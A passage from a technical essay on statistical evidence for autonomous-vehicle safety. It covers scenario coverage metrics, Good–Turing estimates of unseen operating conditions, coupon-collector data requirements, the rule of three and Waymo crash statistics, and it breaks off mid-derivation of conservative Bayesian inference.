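Each count is capped at n, so thousands of easy examples cannot make up for one missing pairing. The simplest Type II metric is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario.

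De Gelder and colleagues tried the metrics on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. With ten scenario categories and 18 tags, Type I coverage was 100% for n = 10, but Type II coverage over time was about 75%. In the other quarter of the time, the vehicle had no neighbour whose behaviour fit any of the categories, or no neighbour at all.

Both percentages depend heavily on which categories and tags are listed. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle in front would have raised the 75% to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" can have the same effect while capturing nothing important. The 18 tags describe the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles. None concerns weather or lighting, so the 100% is not evidence about rain or darkness. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what level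 of coverage is enough and how to measure how much of the TOD the ODD includes.

Joint counts also have to go beyond pairs. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, observe that developers mostly collect coverage arguments for single factors, or for at most two or three together. For the delivery vehicle, a table of pairs would reveal none of the 14 rare combinations, because each involves at least three unusual conditions at once. The table would still look reassuring, since even the rarest pair, night with temporary lights, should appear about three times in 3,000 encounters.

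Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, directly count the combinations of patterns that occur in driving scenes. They turned about 250,000 moments of driving in Boston and Singapore into graphs of roads, vehicles and other objects, and searched these for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following another vehicle. They describe each scene by the set of patterns in it, and label a scene that contains none of them "unknown". That label is worth copying, because a growing number of unknown scenes suggests that the list of patterns is too short. It will still miss some unrepresented scenes. For example, none of the nine patterns involves cones or barriers, so a straight road with a lane closed for repairs is described only as a straight road.

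### Deriving the operating conditions from data

Some of these problems start in step 1, when experts write the ODD by hand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often give the range of a single parameter but find it almost impossible to specify how parameters depend on one another, especially when weather is involved. For example, an aircraft's altitude and speed may each be within range even though that combination never occurs in practice.

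Their method, which they tested on synthetic data and on an aviation case, works backwards from records. It places a bell-shaped function on each recorded operating condition, with the value 1 at that point and values close to 0 far away. For a new condition x, the method combines the values a₁(x), a₂(x) and so on into a single degree of membership:

membership(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × …

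A condition is inside the operational design domain (ODD) if its membership value reaches a threshold. If analysts know of conditions that must be outside, the method narrows the nearby bell-shaped curves until the membership values of those conditions fall below the threshold.

This gives an ODD with gaps and bends where the data have them, which a list of ranges cannot do. It only covers factors that somebody recorded, so if nobody logged whether road signs were hidden, the ODD will not include that factor. The check can also be circular, as in the Warwick example. Developers who derive the ODD from a set of drives, and then check an evaluation set from the same drives against it, will find very little missing.

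### What a mismatch can cost

Suppose the comparison yields a D of 0.05. To see what that does to a failure rate, let q and p be a category's share of the tests and of operation, and h the vehicle's harm rate in it. The harm rate in operation exceeds the rate in testing by the sum of (p − q) × h over all categories. Since h cannot exceed 1, that sum is at most the total of the positive differences, which is D. Hence

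rate in operation ≤ rate in testing + D

A vehicle that failed in 0.0001 of its tests could therefore fail in up to 0.0501 of its encounters on the road, or about 1 in 20. Nothing in D rules out this extreme case, which would occur if the vehicle failed every time in the extra 5% of operation.

D would have to be below 0.0001 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 in this way, and no realistic amount of logging could show that it is. With 32 equally common categories, chance alone would keep the measured distance above 0.0001 until the operator had logged about 500 million encounters.

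A different summary of the mismatch gives a much tighter bound. Let r be the largest ratio p ÷ q, that is, how many times more common any category is in operation than in testing. Then p × h is at most r × q × h in every category, and so

rate in operation ≤ r × rate in testing

If no category is more than twice as common on the road as in the test set, a failure rate of 0.0001 in testing means a rate of at most 0.0002 in operation. When night closures rose from 2% to 20% of the delivery vehicle's encounters, r was 10 and D was 0.18. The failure rate in testing was 1 in 42,000. Adding D to that rate gives an upper bound of about 18% in operation, while multiplying it by r gives 1 in 4,200. The true rate was about 1 in 18,000.

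An unrepresented category has a q of zero, which makes r infinite. The operator can still calculate a bound by applying r only to the represented categories and assuming the vehicle fails every time in the others. If all 14 rare combinations were missing, that assumption alone would add 0.1% to the bound, ten times the allowance. So the operator has to test those combinations, exclude them from the ODD or find some other reason to believe the vehicle copes with them.

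Both bounds also assume that a category is equally dangerous in testing and in operation. If all the tests labelled "rain" took place in drizzle, a cloudburst in operation changes h even though the category counts still match perfectly.

### Reweighting and conformal prediction

Reweighting corrects for a known change in frequencies by multiplying each test result by p ÷ q for its category. It works as long as every category has enough results. Like r, it fails for an unrepresented category because the weight would require division by zero, and there is no result to multiply.

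Categories with very few results are nearly as bad. If a combination makes up 1% of operation and the 3,000 tests contain one example, that example gets a weight of 30. Whether the vehicle passed or failed that one test then changes the estimated failure rate by a full percentage point.

*Conformal prediction*, a popular technique, does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though its guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of data. It turns a single prediction, such as the distance to the nearest cone, into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, say 90%. In the simplest version, developers run the finished model on n held-out examples and sort its errors from smallest to largest, ignoring sign. They take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, then subtract it from each new prediction and add it to the same prediction to get the two ends of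 the range.

The proof assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new example is as likely as any held-out one to appear at any position in the sequence. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that coverage can fall well short of its target when this assumption fails. On a record of electricity use in Australia, where conditions drifted over time, standard intervals with a 90% target had coverage far below 90% for a substantial period.

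Barber and colleagues also prove that if the examples are independent and each held-out example comes from a distribution at distance D from the new example's, the probability that the prediction set contains the true value drops by at most 2D − D². With D = 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes a guarantee of about 80%. D is the distance between the full distributions of inputs and correct answers, which may be much larger than a distance between 32 category counts.

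Their remedy gives more weight to held-out examples that probably resemble current conditions, such as recent ones, and it kept the intervals' coverage close to 90% on the electricity data. Developers have to choose these weights in advance, and the result depends on how well they guess which examples are similar. An earlier method calculates the weights from the ratio of operational to test frequencies, which developers must know or approximate well. That ratio is again infinite for an unrepresented pattern.

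Conformal prediction is of little use to the delivery vehicle's operator even without any distribution shift. A guarantee of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 held-out examples. With only 3,000, the range would have to be set by the 3,001st smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid range is infinite.

### Factors that nobody chose

Like expert catalogues, all of these comparisons can find gaps only along the factors that somebody chose. The delivery vehicle's evaluation set can match operation perfectly in all 32 categories and still contain no closure marked with projected light. Similarly, evaluators who sort a chat assistant's requests only by language and topic can miss that their set has no requests from users writing on behalf of a child.

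Automatic sorting has this limit too. *Clustering* methods group similar scenes without a list of categories, but analysts still decide which features the computer compares. A 2021 review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, notes that the clusters reflect the range of scenarios well only if those features are complete.

Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, greatly reduce the effort of labelling scenes. They fine-tune a large vision-language model on a small set of human labels, use it to label more scenes, and train a small model to reproduce its labels from data the vehicle's perception system has already computed. The labels refer to 95 types of conflict from an American study of human drivers. The tool speeds up the counting in step 5, but this fixed set of types already settles step 2, and it may not include a conflict that arises only because a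 vehicle has no driver.

Analysts can find some of what the listed factors miss by giving every factor an "other" level and reviewing the cases that fall there, or by looking for failures that the listed factors do not explain, as Adee and colleagues did with their lidar data. They can also use how often new patterns still appear in the logs to estimate how much is missing, although this does not identify the missing patterns.

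The industry also seems to have no rule for when to stop looking. For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners who develop or test automated driving systems, each from a different company, in six countries. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed nine open questions about testing practice, its difficulties and its future. Song and colleagues then grouped the answers into themes without fixing a list of topics beforehand.

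The practitioners had many ways to add scenarios, such as mining road data and generating variations with AI, but none reported an established method for judging whether coverage or the realism of generated scenarios was sufficient. To decide whether testing could move on, they combined requirements, coverage figures and accumulated mileage with engineering experience. Some said that time and resources also limited how much they tested. One system analyst described building structured safety arguments but still found it hard to define "safe enough" at the top level of the argument.

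Nine interviewees are too few to represent an industry, and the researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts. Some company may have a good stopping rule that its engineers did not mention or were not free to discuss. Still, five of the nine had worked on automated driving for at least seven years, and a central question in the interviews was when testing is sufficient. A reviewer who finds a coverage threshold in a safety case should therefore ask how the developers chose it, since there is no agreed standard they could have used.

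## Estimating how much of operation has never been seen

Logs contain evidence of how common unseen patterns are, even though nobody can list those patterns. If many kinds of road works occur only once in the delivery vehicle's records, the vehicle met those kinds partly by luck and has probably missed others like them. If every kind occurs dozens of times, little is likely to be missing.

Alan Turing turned this idea into a formula during the Second World War. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, users of the German navy's Enigma machine chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to repeat their choices, such as an entry at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

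### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose the operator sorts the 20,000 logged encounters into categories and finds 60 categories with exactly one encounter and 40 with exactly two. Write n for the number of encounters, f1 for the number of categories seen once and f2 for the number seen twice. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the unseen mass is

U ≈ f1 ÷ n = 60 ÷ 20,000 = 0.3%

The reason is that 60 of the 20,000 logged encounters are each the only one in their category. If any of these were taken out of the logs, its category would not occur among the other 19,999. So an encounter from this source has about a 0.3% chance of being new compared with 19,999 others, and the next one on the road should have nearly the same chance of being new compared with all 20,000.

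A category with frequency p is absent from n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected unseen mass. It occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value of f1 ÷ n. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for a rare category, so f1 ÷ n can estimate the unseen mass without knowing p or how many categories exist. McAllester and Schapire prove that this estimate is too high on average, but by at most 1/n, or 0.005 percentage points here.

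By the same argument, the categories seen exactly once have a total frequency of about 2 × f2 ÷ n, or 0.4%. About 0.7% of future encounters should therefore belong to categories with one logged example or none.

All of this concerns the logs. The current software version's 3,000 encounters will lack many more categories than the logs do, but the operator can identify the missing categories that occur in the logs and write tests for them.

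### How wrong the estimate could be

Esty (1983), in *A Normal Limit Law for a Nonparametric Estimator of the Coverage*, proved that the error of the estimate follows a bell curve in large samples, under certain conditions. The result gives an upper 95% limit of

f1 ÷ n + 1.645 × √(f1 × (1 − f1 ÷ n) + 2 × f2) ÷ n

For the delivery vehicle the square root is 11.8, so the margin is about 0.1 percentage points and the limit is 0.40%.

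McAllester and Schapire prove a limit that holds for any distribution of categories and any sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ,

U ≤ f1 ÷ n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3 ÷ δ) ÷ n)

With δ = 0.05 the margin is 6.5 percentage points and the limit is 6.8%, about 17 times Esty's.

Most of the difference comes from what each formula uses. McAllester and Schapire's margin depends only on n and δ, and it has to be wide enough for the least favourable distribution possible. It would be 6.5 points for any 20,000 encounters, even if no category had occurred just once, and would shrink to 0.01 points only after about 8.5 billion encounters. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.61/n, or a typical error of 0.55 percentage points for 20,000 encounters. Esty's formula gives the same value if every category is equally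 common and has an expected count of about 0.85. About 43% of the logged encounters would then be the only ones of their kind. In the operator's logs the share is 0.3%, and Esty's formula gives a typical error of only 0.06 points.

Loose constants account for some of the rest. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a later, tighter inequality from McAllester and Ortiz. Substituting it into McAllester and Schapire's proof lowers the limit from 6.8% to about 3.6%.

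*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) offers a compromise limit, which also holds for any distribution but has a margin that depends on K, the number of different categories observed. The derivation assumes a log of random length, such as one a vehicle collects by driving for a fixed time. If the 20,000 encounters fell into 500 categories, the upper limit would be about 1.0%.

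The choice matters for the safety case. If the vehicle fails harmfully in 1 in 20,000 encounters of the seen kinds, as before, the limits on U leave room for these harm rates on the unseen kinds:

| Method | Value used for U | Highest permitted harm rate on unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate, no margin | 0.3% | about 1 in 60 |
| Esty | 0.40% | about 1 in 80 |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues, with 500 categories | 1.0% | about 1 in 200 |
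| McAllester and Schapire | 6.8% | about 1 in 1,300 |

Esty's limit is the most useful of these when there are many rare categories, but it is unreliable when there are few. Esty assumed that f1 ÷ n settles at some value above zero as the sample grows. In *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage*, Zhang and Zhang (2009) point out that this never happens if the categories keep fixed frequencies, because f1 ÷ n then falls towards zero. They show that the bell curve is still correct if the expected number of categories seen once or twice keeps growing and no small group of categories accounts for most of the uncertainty. The operator has 100 categories seen once or twice, which is a reasonable basis for using the limit. If it had none, Esty's formula would put U at exactly zero with no margin, which would be unjustified because a layout that makes up 1 in 10,000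 encounters still has a 14% chance of being absent from the logs.

For a set of 2,568 gene fragments from tomato flowers, Zhang and Zhang print a 95% interval of 53.9% to 57.8% for the unseen mass, but their formula gives 53.3% to 58.4%. The printed interval seems to omit the term 2 × f2. Anyone who tests their own code on this example should expect it to differ from the printed result.

### What the limits take for granted

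All of these formulas, including the distribution-free ones, assume that the encounters are independent draws from a source that does not change. Encounters with road works are not independent, because a vehicle passes the same site repeatedly. Suppose the 20,000 encounters came from 800 sites, with 25 at each. An unusual layout could then appear 25 times in the logs and not count towards f1, even though it occurred at only one site.

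The remedy is to count sites instead of encounters. Each of the 60 categories encountered only once must have occurred at a single site, and other categories may have too. The estimate becomes at least 60 ÷ 800, so the operator should expect at least one new category for about every 13 new sites. This is much more worrying than 0.3% of encounters, and it is the relevant figure if the vehicle is about to start work in a new district.

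Requests to a chat assistant come in clusters too. One person may send forty versions of the same question, so evaluators should count how many users sent requests in each category. Requests also follow the news, and a product launch or an epidemic can create categories in which nobody sent a request the month before.

Analysts also have to fix the categories before they look at the counts. If they group all the unusual encounters under "other", f1 falls although nothing on the road has changed. Labelling errors have the opposite effect. If a tool gave 1 in 1,000 encounters a wrong, unique label, it would add 20 false singletons and raise the estimate from 0.3% to 0.4%.

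The operator can test several of these assumptions together by splitting the logs by date. Suppose the first 10,000 encounters contain 70 categories seen once and 45 seen twice. The estimate is then 0.7%, so about 70 of the next 10,000 encounters should belong to categories absent from the first half. This count must include repeats, because U is a share of encounters, not categories. By chance, the count would usually fall between about 40 and 100. A count of 150 would mean that the encounters were clustered or that the streets had changed, and the operator should then not rely on the 0.3%. A random split would not test these assumptions, because both halves would contain the same sites and seasons.

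It is tempting to use the counts to plan further logging too. An extension of the method, the *Good–Toulmin estimator*, predicts how many new categories will appear if the sample grows by a fraction λ:

new categories ≈ λ × f1 − λ² × f2 + λ³ × f3 − …

For another 5,000 encounters, λ is 0.25 and the prediction is about 13 new categories. Once λ exceeds 1, its powers grow instead of shrinking, and *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) warns that the sum can fluctuate wildly. So 20,000 logs can support a forecast for the next 20,000 encounters, but not for the millions that a fleet might meet.

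### One common gap or many rare ones

An unseen mass of 0.3% could consist of a few fairly common layouts or thousands of very rare ones. The operator would respond differently in each case, because one more month of logging would probably capture the common layouts but only a small fraction of the rare ones.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, therefore bound the frequency of the most common unseen category. They work with records of whether each category was present or absent at each sampling unit. If there are M possible categories, then with probability at least 1 − α every unseen one has a frequency of at most

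ln(M ÷ α) ÷ n

For 1,000 possible categories and 20,000 independent encounters, this is about 1 in 2,000. An unseen mass of 0.3% would then have to include at least six categories.

Colombi and colleagues warn against setting M to the number of categories that turned out to be missing. The choice of which categories to count then depends on the data, so the stated confidence no longer holds. They also prove that if the number of possible categories is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on n and α alone, so their bound for that case uses the observed counts.

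### Splitting categories more finely

U is defined only relative to a chosen set of categories. Suppose the operator also records whether each closure is on the left or the right, and both sides are equally common. The 60 categories seen once remain 60 singletons. Each of the 40 categories seen twice has an even chance of splitting into two singletons, which adds 40 on average. Categories seen three or more times can add more, so f1 rises to at least 100 on average and the estimate rises from 0.3% to at least 0.5%. If the operator keeps adding details, every encounter eventually becomes unique and the estimate reaches 100%.

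The estimate is still meaningful, because the total risk is the same however finely the patterns are divided. Finer categories increase U, but they should also lower the harm rate on unseen patterns, because a left-hand version of a familiar closure is not very different from the original. Coarser categories reduce U but count unfamiliar variants as seen. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that takes U from a coarse division and the harm rate on unseen patterns from a fine one.

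### The coupon-collector method

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask how much driving data is enough. They treat this as a *coupon-collector problem*, like working out how many packets of football cards someone has to buy to complete a set.

The method sorts recorded driving into scenario types and measures how often each occurs. Analysts then add one imaginary type with an assumed frequency, p_new, and scale the other frequencies down so that the total is still 1. A computer draws types at random at these frequencies until it has drawn every type at least once, and repeats this many times. The required number of samples, S, is the number of draws by which 95% of these runs are complete. If the developers have more than S samples and no new type has turned up, they declare the list complete for types with a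 frequency of at least p_new.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four sets of frequencies, three invented and one based on American driving data. With p_new at 1 in 1,000, three of the sets needed about 3,000 samples, which matches the 3/p rule for seeing one rare pattern. The remaining set needed about 46,000 because it already contained types as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the simulation had to run until those appeared.

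Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to HighD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network on 9,841 three-second scenes to group similar ones, with room for 64, 128 or 256 categories. (In the largest version it used only 253.) The number of scenes required for 95% confidence was:

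| Assumed frequency of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 scenes are enough in only one of the nine cases, the one with 64 categories where a new category is as common as 1 in 1,000.

Roßberg and colleagues conclude that the number of categories matters, whereas Hauer and colleagues found almost no effect. The two results are more compatible than they appear, because the number of categories affects S only if some of the known ones are about as rare as the imaginary one, or rarer. In the bottom row, the imaginary category is by far the rarest, and the differences disappear. In the top row, the jump to about 30,000 would be expected if the rarest of the 128 categories contained a single scene, since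 three times 9,841 is about 29,500. In that case, the requirement depends on a frequency that the analysts estimated from one example.

Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions their formula required, and they ask readers to treat the results as approximate. The formula seems to have required so many because they set the permitted error to 0.01 of a scene, where Hauer and colleagues had meant 1% of the average, so 100,000 is probably plenty. A more serious problem is that Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that scenes before a left lane change, a right lane change and no lane change were about equally common. Real motorway drivers mostly stay in lane, so the category frequencies, and the data requirements that follow from them, do not describe real traffic.

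In the study, using 253 categories instead of 64 made the scenes within each category more alike, but it raised the data requirement in the top row ninefold. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

Analysts choose p_new, and Hauer and colleagues concede that the choice is difficult, so a safety case should not present it as a finding. With 20,000 independent encounters, the delivery vehicle's operator could claim completeness only for types more common than about 1 in 6,700. That claim would not cover a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, which alone could use up the whole allowance for harmful failures. The method also assumes that only one type is missing. If there were 100 types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, about five would still be missing after 30,000 encounters. Together they would make up 0.05% of operation, five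 times the allowance. The Good–Turing estimate is better suited to the safety argument because it covers the combined frequency of all missing types, however rare they are.

Neither method can help if the data come from the wrong place. Hauer and colleagues point out that someone who keeps collecting data in the flatlands is unlikely to discover what happens in the mountains.

### Blind-Spot Mass

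A category with one or two examples is hardly better tested than one with none. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a minimum number of examples, τ, and measure the share of operation that falls short of it:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than τ examples

Here a *state* is a category of operating conditions, and P(x) is the frequency of state x in operation. When τ = 1, B equals the unseen mass U. For the delivery vehicle, B(2) is the 0.7% calculated earlier.

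Pal and colleagues report that B(5) is about 95% in two unrelated settings, hospital admissions and activity recognition from wrist sensors. They infer that most of operation is effectively unseen in machine-learning systems generally. If they were right, almost any evaluation set would seem badly inadequate.

They describe the method as Good–Turing estimation, but they also state that they computed all the results by replacing P(x) with the observed frequency. This gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so B(1) would be zero for any dataset. The error is smaller for larger τ. The observed-frequency version counts the samples in states with one to τ − 1 examples, while the Good–Turing version also counts those in states with exactly τ.

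The hospital figure shows how much this matters. Pal and colleagues sorted 275 admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, and a B(5) of 0.949 corresponds to 261 of them. The other 14 admissions belong to codes with at least five examples each, and at most one of those codes can have exactly five. The Good–Turing version would therefore lie between 94.9% and 96.7%. So the shortcut made the result slightly too low, if anything, and does not explain why it is so high.

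The small sample and the fine categories explain the high B(5). A diagnosis code has to account for about 1.8% of admissions before it can be expected to appear five times among 275. Even with 200 equally common codes, and so no heavy tail, B(5) would still be about 95% on average. The result therefore shows that 275 admissions are too few to provide five examples of most diagnoses, which is unsurprising.

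The wrist-sensor result depends on the division in the same way. Pal and colleagues obtained the 95% only after dividing the sensor's tilt and the wearer's movement into especially fine steps. Five activities whose counts they list, including walking and falling forwards, each accounted for at least 122 of the 1,674 recorded windows. None of these would be a blind spot at τ = 5 if activity alone defined the state.

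A separate test used PAMAP2, a public dataset of recordings from body-worn sensors, and defined the states in increasing detail. Two people's recordings contained 14 states when activity alone defined them, 44 after adding six levels of tilt and 78 after adding three levels of movement intensity. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same. Neighbouring windows among the 1,533 also overlapped by half, so many states had fewer independent examples than their counts suggest.

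The threshold is still a useful addition to the Good–Turing estimate because it draws attention to barely tested categories. But a blind-spot mass of 95% does not mean that the system fails in 95% of operation, since a model may perform well in states it has encountered only four times or never. A reviewer who receives such a figure should ask how finely the analysts divided the states, and how the figure changes with a coarser division that still separates cases needing different responses.

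### Residual risk in fuzzing

Software testers face the same problem when they use a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. If the fuzzer runs for a week and finds nothing, they still need to know how likely the next input is to reveal a vulnerability. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates this probability with the Good–Turing method, which ecologists use to estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught.

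Böhme treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species. The share of inputs whose path no other input has taken estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. If the tester's tools can recognise a vulnerability when an input triggers it, and no input has triggered one, the chance that the next input will expose a vulnerability is no higher than the chance that it will take a new path. Testers can set a target, such as 1 in 100 million, and stop when the estimate falls below it.

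The target needs to take account of the number of inputs. Böhme reports that Google's fuzzing service generated about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. At roughly 200 billion inputs a day per project, a 1 in 100 million chance of discovery per input would initially mean about 2,000 discoveries a day in each project.

Böhme tested the estimators on six security-critical open-source programs, running the popular fuzzer AFL for a total of 8.2 months. The estimators' bias was reasonably low and shrank as the campaigns went on. This is encouraging because AFL does not draw its inputs independently. It keeps any input that reaches a new path and generates many variations of it.

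Such an *adaptive* search can distort the estimate in two ways. The variations often follow the path that the tool has just found, so that path soon stops being a singleton and f1 falls, even if the rest of the program is as unexplored as before. The search may also get better at finding new paths as it learns, and an average over the whole campaign then understates the chance that the next input will find one. Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs that this fuzzer generates, and a path that it reaches once in a billion inputs may be one that ordinary users take every day.

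The same distortions arise when engineers search a simulator for road works that the delivery vehicle mishandles, or when testers refine prompts that nearly made a chat assistant fail. These searches find faults well, but the number of singletons they produce depends on the search strategy and is weak evidence about the street or the users. The operator should therefore calculate f1 ÷ n from ordinary driving alone. Any new kind of road works that a search finds can still go into the evaluation set.

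## Bounding the failure rate without listing the unseen cases

The operator can bound the vehicle's overall failure rate, including failures on unseen kinds of road works, if the test encounters are a random sample of real operation. Rare and unknown patterns then appear in the tests about as often as they do on the road, so the observed failure rate already includes them and nobody has to list them or sort the encounters into categories. Even a perfect estimate of the unseen mass measures only how often unseen kinds occur, not how often the vehicle fails on them.

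Suppose that 100 unidentified layouts each make up 1 in a million encounters, and that the vehicle fails harmfully in all of them. Together they produce a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the most that is allowed. The operator's logs would probably contain only one or two of these layouts, but a random sample of 30,000 test encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single harmful failure would show that something is wrong.

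### The rule of three

Write q for the probability that the vehicle fails harmfully in a random encounter. If encounters are independent, the vehicle completes n of them without a harmful failure with probability (1 − q)^n. The *rule of three* comes from asking which q would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so

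q ≈ 3 ÷ n

Any higher q would make the clean record less likely, so 3 ÷ n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. The current version's 3,000 clean encounters support a limit of 1 in 1,000, ten times the operator's target. A limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean encounters. With one harmful failure, it needs about 47,000 encounters in total, and with two, about 63,000.

The 95% means that a vehicle that fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters would pass this test 5% of the time. It does not mean that a vehicle that passes has a 95% probability of being better than 1 in 1,000. The distinction matters when developers have several attempts. If they test ten versions that all fail in 1 in 1,000 encounters, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 3,000 encounters without failing. A safety case should therefore mention the versions that did not pass.

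The limit also applies only to the average failure rate over all encounters, so a vehicle could fail every time in a layout that makes up 1 in 50,000 encounters and still meet the target.

Evaluators of a chat assistant can use the same rule if they draw requests at random from real traffic and grade the answers. They can do this without knowing in advance what users ask about, as long as they can recognise a harmful answer.

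### How far testing alone can go

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used arithmetic of this kind to argue that testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument in another paper that year. Civil aviation sets limits such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation by a single system.

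Littlewood and Strigini also showed that an assessor who knows almost nothing about a system and then observes n failure-free demands should give it only about an even chance of surviving the next n. For the delivery vehicle, that means about an even chance of another 3,000 clean encounters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts the lesson of this 1990s work on civil aviation, which was that substantial confidence has to come partly from sources other than observed safe operation.

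Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe.

Koopman and Wagner point out that developers probably could not afford to repeat such a campaign before every software update. Only large-scale deployment can therefore remove the uncertainty, but that uncertainty is itself a reason not to deploy. Koopman and Wagner propose accepting a reasonable expectation of safety at launch, provided the developer has followed sound engineering practice and monitors near misses closely afterwards.

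### What robotaxi mileage can settle

When *Certified Control* (2021) compared Waymo's mileage with the RAND figure, the company had driven about 20 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND distance. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

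| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These numbers are large enough to settle the comparison for injuries and airbag deployments in the places where Waymo drives, and probably for serious injuries too. A fleet that should expect up to about nine serious-injury crashes could have only three by luck, but nine would still be 85% below the human figure. One weakness is that Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

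The mileage is too small to settle the comparison for deaths. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 national rate, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the RAND test. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and does not report them separately.

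An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Empty vehicles complicate the injury figures because they have no passengers to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is on board, fell by a similar amount.

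An overall reduction in crashes provides little evidence about rare conditions. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities with hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also sorts crashes by type, and the reductions vary. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by 95% at intersections but by only 41% in rear-end collisions. There were 9 head-on crashes against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. Waymo's crash types do not include road works, and a rate per mile cannot show how often a vehicle fails when it encounters them.

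The figures also combine data from all software releases. Waymo uses them to check its safety judgements after deployment and relies on its safety case to decide whether a new release is ready.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Bayesian inference* can include what the operator knew before the tests, which the rule of three ignores. The assessor describes beliefs about q as a probability distribution, called the *prior*, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and when tests have produced no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior that they had to make up.

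*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less of the assessor, who states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system never fails. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result. Peter Bishop, Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues published an early version for conventional software in 2011. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the approach to self-driving cars, for which an assessor has to allow for occasional failures.

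Let θ be the belief that the vehicle never fails, so that q = 0. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, belongs to values of q above zero, and the assessor does not say which. Suppose that all of it sits at a single value x. After n clean encounters, the expected probability of a harmful failure in the next one is

E(x) = (1 − θ) × x × (1 − x)^n ÷ (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − x)^n)

The denominator is the probability of the clean record, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by a failure. If x is large, the vehicle would probably have failed already, so the clean record nearly rules it out. If x is tiny, it does little harm. The worst value lies in between. To find it, write t for n × x and replace (1 − x)^n with e^(−t), which is accurate for large n. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

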